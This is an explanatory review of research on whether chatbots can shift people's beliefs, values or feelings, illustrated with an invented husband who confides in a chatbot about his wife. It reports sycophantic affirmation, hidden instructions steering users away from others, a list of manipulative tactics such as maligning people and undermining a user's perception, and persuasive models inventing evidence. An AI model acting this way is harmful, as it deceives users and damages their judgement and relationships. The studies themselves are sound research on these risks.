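# Can AI systems change a person's beliefs, values, personality or feelings toward a spouse? The evidence on AI manipulation of individuals

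## What would count as an AI changing a person?

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations with people. Most current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce a plausible reply. Some are general assistants, while others, called companion chatbots, play the part of a friend, confidant or romantic partner. People now talk to both kinds about their marriages, grievances and moral doubts, and some families say that a chatbot turned a relative against them. The evidence on whether chatbots can do this comes from randomised experiments, from studies that examine real conversations without a comparison group, and from individual cases in which the chatbot's role is often only alleged.

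In an invented case, Tom, who has been married for nine years, talks to a chatbot about his wife Anna most evenings for six weeks. By the end he is hostile to Anna, and his sister blames the chatbot. Whether his sister is right depends partly on what changed in him, which could be any of several things.

Tom may have a new belief, something he takes to be true, such as that Anna lies about where she goes. Researchers usually measure a belief as agreement with a statement on a scale such as 0 to 100. He may also have a new feeling (coldness when she walks in) or a new intention (to see a lawyer). A change of value would go deeper. A value is a lasting standard for judging what is right or important, and Tom might now rank independence above loyalty. A personality trait, such as extraversion, is a stable pattern of feeling and behaving that shows across situations and years. If Tom had become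 more irritable, his colleagues would notice it too. His self-concept, the way he describes his own traits, might also change. He might start calling himself someone who always gives too much while being just as generous as before.

Hostility to one person is weak evidence that someone's values or personality have changed. A man who has always valued honesty will get angry if he comes to believe that his wife is lying, even though his values have not changed.

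### How much people change anyway

Feelings can change within an hour, and intentions often change with them. Specific beliefs vary in how easily they change. One correction is enough to end the belief that Anna came home at midnight, while the belief that she is selfish can survive a lot of contrary evidence.

Values and traits change more slowly, though not as slowly as their definitions might suggest. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and tested whether those who cared more than others about a value, such as security, still did so later. The measure was a rank-order correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order and 0 if the earlier order doesn't predict the later one. It averaged 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 over the full twelve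 years. Real change would accumulate over time, so the small drop suggests that much of the change in rank is noise in how people answer questionnaires. Traits look broadly similar. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation over six years was 0.56.

Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, looked at average levels instead, using eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. From one year of age to the next, average scores for the five main personality traits, self-esteem and relationship satisfaction each changed by about 0.02 of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people). These are averages for whole age groups, so a marriage that gets worse can offset one that improves, and a single person can change much more. Still, it would be unusual for a chatbot to shift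 a trait within a few weeks and for that shift to last, whereas it would not be unusual for one to leave someone annoyed for an evening.

### One reply, three descriptions

Persuasion is changing someone's mind or behaviour through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influencing someone in a way that bypasses their judgement, by deceiving them, hiding one's aims or exploiting their weaknesses. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image whether or not this is warranted. The same message can be an example of any of these.

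Suppose Tom tells a chatbot that Anna forgot his job interview, went out with colleagues, and obviously no longer cares about him. The chatbot replies that Anna seems to have stopped making room for him, and that he deserves a partner who notices what matters to him.

If Tom has spent weeks describing such evenings, and the chatbot has asked for Anna's side and gone through the other explanations, its reply is fair persuasion. It offers an honest opinion, which may be correct, and gives reasons that he can check.

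Now suppose the chatbot has only that one message. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic, and this one meets them all. The user gives a cue ("obviously no longer cares"), the reply shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy or scrutiny, in this case because the chatbot never asks whether Anna knew the date. The reply is sycophantic even if Anna has stopped caring, because the definition does not require a factual error. Sympathy alone would not qualify. A useful check is to send the same facts with the opposite slant, so that Tom worries he is too demanding. If the chatbot then advises him to give Anna more space, its advice depends on Tom's slant rather than on the facts.

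*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes calling language models "complacent" rather than "sycophantic", because a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. The objection is fair as far as motives go, but "sycophancy" has become the usual term, and it is harmless as long as it refers only to a pattern in the replies.

Finally, suppose the company behind the chatbot has written a system prompt (instructions that users normally do not see) telling it to keep people talking and to discourage them from spending their evenings with anyone else. The same reply, word for word, is now manipulation, because it plays on Tom's loneliness to serve an aim he cannot see. To know which description fits, an observer needs the earlier conversation, the replies to other versions of the message, and the hidden instructions, none of which Tom's sister has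 when she reads over his shoulder.

### The dispute over manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) reviews the main answers and the problems with each.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the secret system prompt well but fits nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure badly, since people commonly call these manipulative even though the target can hardly miss them. Tom would notice, for example, if a companion chatbot pleaded with him not to log off and have dinner with Anna.

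A rival answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, because someone being guilt-tripped still deliberates. If it means any influence other than rational argument, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a date. Massimo Renzo proposes instead that the manipulator exploits the target's reasoning rather than switching it off, so that the target responds badly to the reasons he has. Tom may reason soundly from a picture of his marriage that leaves out Anna's side. It is still unsettled whether the reasons that count are those the target would recognise himself, those that serve his interests, or moral ones.

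On Anne Barnhill's account, manipulation makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be, typically in ways that are not in that person's self-interest. But harm alone is not an adequate test. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, although it would have been better to get there by honest means. Growing hostile to a spouse is likewise not always a harm, so neither bad feelings nor a good result can show whether someone was manipulated.

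Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to chatbots. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system can learn manipulative behaviour its designers never wanted, either by imitating human text or because training rewards it for approval, clicks or time spent. If manipulation requires a conscious aim, such a system does not manipulate anyone. Michael Klenk instead defines a manipulator as someone who disregards whether their method of influence shows the target any good reasons. This definition seems to fit chatbots best because it focuses on how the influence works, though it also makes much ordinary sycophancy count as manipulation.

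AI researchers tend to combine several definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, often covertly, and researchers at Google DeepMind treat it as persuasion that deliberately undermines a person's capacity to reason. The choice of definition doesn't affect how much Tom changed. Experiments are much better at measuring the size of a change than at showing whether the means were fair.

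### How the experiments work

The basic design is to measure people before and after a conversation with an AI, and compare them with people randomly assigned to something else. A good study also includes another measurement days or weeks later to see how much of any change remains.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the DeepMind study, used this design with 10,101 participants. Each person first rated a belief or preference, in most tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Roughly two thirds then had at least five exchanges with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, while the rest turned over information cards. Everyone then gave a second rating.

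The study needs a comparison group because people also change on their own. Tom tends to open the chatbot on his worst evenings, and anger at its peak usually subsides, so a researcher who only compared his mood before and after might wrongly credit the chatbot with calming him. Over six weeks, a failing marriage would make him feel worse, and the researcher might wrongly blame the chatbot. Random assignment addresses both problems because people in the untreated group also have bad evenings and failing marriages. It also addresses self-selection, because people who choose to discuss a spouse with a chatbot every night may already be unhappier than others.

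What the comparison group does matters just as much. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group's cards were one-sided, so a difference of zero would have meant that the chatbot moved people as much as the cards did, not that it had no effect. An experiment on marital quarrels faces the same choice of comparison. If people who use a chatbot that takes their side are compared with people who do nothing, the difference includes any effect of dwelling on the quarrel. A comparison with an even-handed chatbot isolates the effect of taking sides. Only a comparison with a sympathetic friend would show whether the AI adds anything to the influence people already have on each other.

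Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Someone who argues with a chatbot about a policy and then sees the same question again can work out the purpose. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect by telling some of their 2,252 participants what result to expect. In one task, participants chose how much of a dollar to share with a stranger. Of those told that people would give more, 57% thought this was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of an uninformed group. The informed group gave 35 cents on average and the uninformed group gave 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the three experiments, the demand effects were probably smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is about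 the size estimated by an earlier pooled analysis of mostly in-person studies.

This is reassuring for online experiments with large effects, but less so for those with small effects. None of the three tasks concerned something participants cared deeply about. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to gaming. People attached to a companion chatbot might likewise protect it by playing down its effects on them.

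Researchers can reasonably ask Tom how angry he is with Anna before and after he talks to the chatbot. Asking him whether the chatbot made him angry is a poor test, because people often cannot see what influenced them and, as Carroll and colleagues note, the question itself can nudge them towards yes. It is also easier to state an intention than to act on it, so some experiments ask participants to make a sacrifice, such as giving up part of their payment to support a cause.

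### Reading an effect size

Suppose an experiment measures hostility towards a partner on a 7-point scale. The untreated group averages 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the group that talked to a one-sided chatbot averages 3.2. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, so d is 0.2 here. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same d would be a shift of 5 points.

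If scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of the treated group still score below the untreated average at d = 0.2, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect. At d = 0.8, about 21% do. Whether an effect is small also depends on what changed. An effect of 0.2 is unremarkable for a momentary feeling, but for a personality trait it would be about ten times the average yearly change that Wright and colleagues found.

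Some studies instead report odds ratios, which apply when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a person switched sides. If 20 of 100 untreated people switch, the odds are 20 to 80. If 33 of 100 treated people switch, the odds are 33 to 67. The odds ratio is then about 2, although the share of people who switch is only 33%, up from 20%.

The same average shift can also come from very different patterns. The average is 0.2 points if everyone moves by 0.2, or if nine people in ten don't move and the tenth moves by two points, which on a 7-point scale may be the difference between irritation and contempt. The families who blame a chatbot are describing someone like that tenth person.

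## How far can a conversation with an AI move a person's beliefs?

Researchers have measured chatbots' effect on political opinions far more often than their effect on private beliefs, since thousands of strangers can answer the same question about taxes or immigration. In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to persuade them. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

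After one short chat with a model, people in the average condition were 9.4 points closer to its stance than the control group. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a Cohen's d of just under 0.4. People who initially disagreed with the stance moved by 15.2 points, perhaps partly because they had more room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points overall, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

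In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Among more than 2,000 Americans, opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris shifted by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The shift was larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. A likely reason is that most Americans had already heard the arguments for and against Trump many times, while few had a settled view on psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. Even the American shift was bigger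 than David Rand, a senior author, would expect from a campaign advert. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

### Chatbots against expert humans

Whether 9 points is a lot depends on how much a human persuader could achieve in the same time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with either a language model or a human. The researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

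The AI moved participants by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of human persuaders did, even though the best humans could win prizes of up to £1,000. Random members of the public moved participants by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had some 10,000 such conversations behind them, moved them by 6.9 points, and the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2. The most persuasive human group, 56 competitive debaters, moved them by 8.3 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

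These averages don't show how many participants switched sides. Among those who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters train with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of one point could easily be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

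The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. Changing people's opinions does not guarantee changing their behaviour, though. In earlier work by the same research group, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions and donate. A chatbot's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on actions, and conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action.

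All the human persuaders were strangers typing into a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. It may not hold, for example, against a friend of Tom's who has known the couple for years.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In the 2025 British experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a dialogue with the same model. The dialogue was 41% more persuasive than the message for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for its larger GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. However, the gap in the British experiments was only three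 or four points, which a smaller study can easily miss.

Facts persuade people more than psychological techniques do. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. That plain instruction also did better than two well-known techniques, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and shared experience). Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

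This would also explain why the AI lost its lead over the debaters when it was slowed down. The restriction cut its output from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. It is still unclear why claims persuade. Each one may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

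Training affects a model's persuasiveness more than size does. In the 2025 experiments, a model built with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two releases of GPT-4o, which probably differed only in OpenAI's later training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would move a person most, and used it to choose from at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, so a persuasive chatbot can be built without a large company's resources.

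Giving a chatbot personal data about the person it was trying to persuade made it only slightly more persuasive, though many people fear this kind of targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's opinion and explanation of it. In the other two, they trained models on this information and nine demographic and political details, such as age, gender and party. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

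Earlier work had suggested that tailoring was more powerful. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, for example, people rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive. Those ratings measure how convincing a message seems, which is easier to raise than agreement with its conclusion. Still, the small gain of 0.43 points does not show what happens when a chatbot has heard about someone's marital troubles for six weeks, which gives it far more information than nine facts about a voter. People also reveal their reasons during any conversation, so a model that starts with no information about them soon has some.

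### More persuasive and less accurate

Most of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments were true. Hackenburg and colleagues had another model check 466,769 claims against the web, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of them as accurate.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older release, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Rand's explanation, in Scientific American, is that a model told to keep producing evidence eventually runs out of good evidence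 and starts inventing it. In the voter experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates in all three countries.

The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

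That is only mildly reassuring, because participants could not identify the false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Someone who feels well informed after such a conversation therefore has no good reason to trust that feeling.

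The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made them about 5 percentage points more accurate and left them about as persuasive as before.

### Conspiracy beliefs

The same abilities can move people towards the truth. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which a chatbot argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell sharply (d = 0.79 and d = 1.15). Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs serve needs other than accuracy, like belonging to a group, and that brief exposure to evidence could not change them.

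A conversation with an AI might change people's beliefs because they defer to a machine they see as neutral, because the patient back-and-forth lowers their defences, or because the evidence convinces them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing one part of the conversation at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, a model restated it in a sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The analysis included only those who rated it at least 50. The first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, compared the standard conversation with several variants.

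| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so it may have missed modest contributions from the other ingredients.

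A second experiment, with 903 people, added a control group that talked to the AI about unrelated topics such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message written in reply to the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, which suggests that dialogue helps somewhat but is not essential. The effect was slightly larger among people who trusted AI more, though people with low trust still changed their minds. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the standard conversation. Most of the others still believed the theory, though often with less confidence.

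The result for the brief version doesn't fit well with the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. The brief version contained about eight fewer claims than the standard conversation. At the rate from the political experiments, that should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. Instead, belief fell slightly more than in the standard conversation, and a reduction that large lies outside the 95% range of the estimate. Participants had explained their reasons in advance, so the chatbot could rebut them specifically. A few facts that address a person's own reasons may persuade as much as many general ones.

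Costello and others have since shown that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. Whether a model moves people toward or away from the truth depends on what it is instructed to argue.

### Chatbots with no instructions to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that has not been told to argue for a side. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested models under this condition with 4,088 Americans. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of twelve topics, covering 65 policy proposals in all, with one of six widely used models. The rest were a control group and talked about travel.

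About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, including the random variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice, so they overstate the chatbot's influence.

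To judge whether the influence was good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with the results of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers bring together a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and measure their opinions before and after. This standard is appealing because people can accept the process as fair even if they disagree about which policies are right. Proposals that gained support in earlier polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The control group showed no sign of this pattern.

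The chatbot conversations lacked one benefit of deliberation, a narrower gap between the parties. Deliberative polls moved the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together, while the chatbot conversations, which included no one from the other side, left them about as far apart as before. The spread of opinion on each question shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar results do not imply similar reasoning. A chatbot might lead people to the same conclusions as a citizens' assembly through much worse reasoning.

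A chatbot that takes the user's side can make the user's opinions more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, that compared chatbots told to affirm the user's views with chatbots told to challenge them. Americans talked about gun control in the first experiment and about abortion, immigration or universal healthcare in the second, while control groups talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Brief conversations with the affirming chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect.

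People preferred the affirming chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but they saw the challenging ones as highly biased. They also came away with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment separated the effects of flattery and facts by having some chatbots only validate or disagree, while others also supplied information. Validation mainly made the conversation enjoyable, while a one-sided selection of facts made opinions more extreme. A chatbot could therefore push someone further in the direction they were already leaning without flattering them.

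### How long the changes last

Most of the immediate shift fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the voter experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The 2024 conspiracy study, however, followed participants for two months and reported a durable reduction in belief.

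The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. The small remaining effect on opinions counts against a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, because that would be unlikely to last ten months.

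*Durable attitude change using active processing*, an 18-week study from the University of Waterloo, used the much older GPT-3.5 to argue about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument: the consequences of a policy, moral duties, emotion, or a story. All four changed opinions at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. By seven weeks only the stories had a detectable effect, although the overall change across all four was still present at 18 weeks.

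There is weak evidence that facts persuade people more at first, while stories have a more lasting effect. It comes from one study that compared four kinds of argument, and the effect of one kind may have outlasted the others by chance. Another result also supports this pattern. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds more, whereas remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

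These figures measure the effect that remains after the conversation on an issue has ended. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it. Tom returns to the subject of Anna most evenings, so a belief that would otherwise fade within months may persist.

### Beliefs about someone close

Nearly all of these beliefs concern public matters, such as taxes, candidates, kidney markets and secret plots. Beliefs about a spouse differ in ways that could make a chatbot either less or more persuasive. A model can produce dozens of facts about immigration in a few minutes, but it knows only what Tom types about Anna, so it cannot overwhelm him with new evidence. Tom also has nine years of his own evidence, and in the voter experiments the people who knew least were the easiest to persuade.

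However, a chatbot needs no outside knowledge to select facts one-sidedly, which is what made opinions more extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Tom supplies the facts himself, probably on a bad evening, and the chatbot only has to dwell on those that fit his suspicion. He may never hear the opposing case about his marriage unless he asks Anna, whereas someone with a one-sided view of immigration will eventually hear the other side in the news or at work.

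## What happens when the AI's influence is hidden from the user?

The voters in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Tom would get no such warning if the company behind his chatbot had instructed it to keep him away from Anna. Several research teams have therefore given an AI an aim and hidden it from participants. These studies mostly compare slanted advice with neutral advice or none, so they don't isolate the effect of the secrecy. Secrecy may add little, since telling people in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its effect.

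### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

In the largest of these studies, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments, covering three subjects in each of three countries. Participants discussed a national policy question (such as whether police should use live facial recognition), divided an imaginary £1,000 or its equivalent between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

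One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of arguing for one side and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group's chatbot had the same kind of goal, but its instructions did not mention these tactics, and it was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, which they call propensity, and how far people's beliefs and choices moved compared with the card group, which they call efficacy. Propensity is the share of replies that contain at least one of eight tactics:

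- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- unfairly blaming or maligning a person or group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model counted the tactics in the policy conversations. They appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. These rates are approximate because the counting model was correct on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set weighted towards difficult ones.

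Efficacy includes any change of mind, even one that a fair argument produced. The table, calculated from the study's published counts, shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended on the side that the chatbot or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden aim | Chatbot with a hidden aim and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
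| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On the topic of policy, more than tripling the rate of manipulative replies made almost no difference to how many people switched, and the gap between 46% and 49% could easily be chance. How often the AI used manipulation was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked in the one subject where the researchers measured both.

The instructions did make a difference in health, where 55% of participants switched with them and 41% without. But this may be mostly because the instructions made the chatbot better to talk to, rather than because of manipulation. Participants rated the health chatbot without the instructions as less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3), and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules made the model stiff on medical topics.

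In policy conversations, people were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it maligned others or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. A chatbot would need these last two tactics to turn someone against a spouse. But these are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tactics and outcomes they examined. A chatbot may also resort to guilt because the person is already resisting.

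### Differences between subjects and countries

DeepMind describes the chatbot as least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by people who had tried the supplements. With manipulative instructions, the chatbot won over a larger share of opponents in health (55%) than in policy (49%), so the ranking of subjects depends partly on the cards used for comparison.

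Some people also acted on their new views. About 40% of those who had discussed a policy with either chatbot agreed to sign a petition for the chatbot's side, compared with 34% of the card group. In finance, around 60% of the chatbot groups staked some of a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of the card group. The chatbots had no clear effect on donations to policy groups or on spending on supplements.

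Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. On policy and health, they were less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more likely to commit to an action or give up money. Americans were more likely than Britons to become more convinced of their existing policy views and to donate. These comparisons combine the groups within each country, so they don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

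### Hidden aims in personal advice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied advice closer to the kind Tom seeks. Each of the 233 participants worked through three scenarios. For some, these were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker. For the others, they were about emotional problems, namely low self-esteem, criticism at work and a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the good option was dealing with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

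Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with a version of GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. The neutral version had instructions to serve the user's interests. A manipulative version secretly earned 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third version used the same scoring system and also had a list of established psychological strategies.

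In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative version and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative versions. The paper gives two figures for the neutral version, 28% and 36%. The list of strategies did not measurably raise the rate of harmful switches, just as manipulative instructions made little difference on policy topics in the DeepMind study.

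The scenarios were hypothetical. Participants played an invented user whose question the researchers had already written, so nobody was in conflict with a real friend. The neutral version also led people to switch to the good option in 28% of emotional cases, so the gap between 42% and 13% combines the harm done by bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The gap would probably have been smaller if the comparison group had received no advice.

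In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States each chose an everyday question they might ask a chatbot about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user emotionally reliant on it and playing down support from other people. In others, it had a benign hidden aim, such as encouraging the user to seek that support. Control groups talked to a model with no hidden aim.

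When the model had a harmful aim, users' beliefs moved about 10 points in the intended direction, compared with a 1.4-point shift in the control groups. Benign aims had no clear effect, perhaps because users already agreed with the sensible advice. Giving the model a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances made no clear difference, which is consistent with the small gains from personalisation in the political experiments.

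Averaging harmful and benign aims together gives a much weaker result. Shen and colleagues report an average shift of 5.8 points across all the groups with a hidden aim, which differs from the controls by d = 0.20, but the separate averages for those groups imply a figure closer to 4. The median shift was 2 points with a hidden aim and 0 without one, and the average across everyone in the study was 3.3. The 10-point effect of harmful aims is more useful for judging the danger.

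### Could the average conceal a susceptible minority?

Individual shifts varied widely around these averages, but the standard deviation was 22.1 points both with and without a hidden aim. The wide spread is therefore not good evidence that a few people are highly susceptible to hidden influence. People's ratings change for many reasons, including second thoughts, careless use of the slider and the conversation itself, so a large shift in one person does not show that the hidden aim caused it.

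Harmful aims moved people about 8.6 points further than the control conversations did. If one person in ten had accounted for that whole difference, each of them would have had to move an extra 86 points, almost the full length of the scale, and the standard deviation would have risen to about 34. It was actually 21 and 23 in the two groups exposed to harmful aims. Unless the hidden aims made everyone else's answers vary less, the effect must have been spread over many people.

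The study could still have missed a smaller minority who reacted extremely. If one person in fifty had moved 50 points further than the rest, the standard deviation would have increased from 22 to only about 23, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance with roughly 340 people exposed to harmful aims. The study also couldn't have identified which people these were.

Finding such people would require testing the same person several times, or showing that a trait measured beforehand predicts who is swayed. Sabour and colleagues tried the second approach. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in the financial scenarios. People with more trust in AI seemed to as well, but that link could be due to chance. Neither result shows who would be at risk in a dispute with a spouse.

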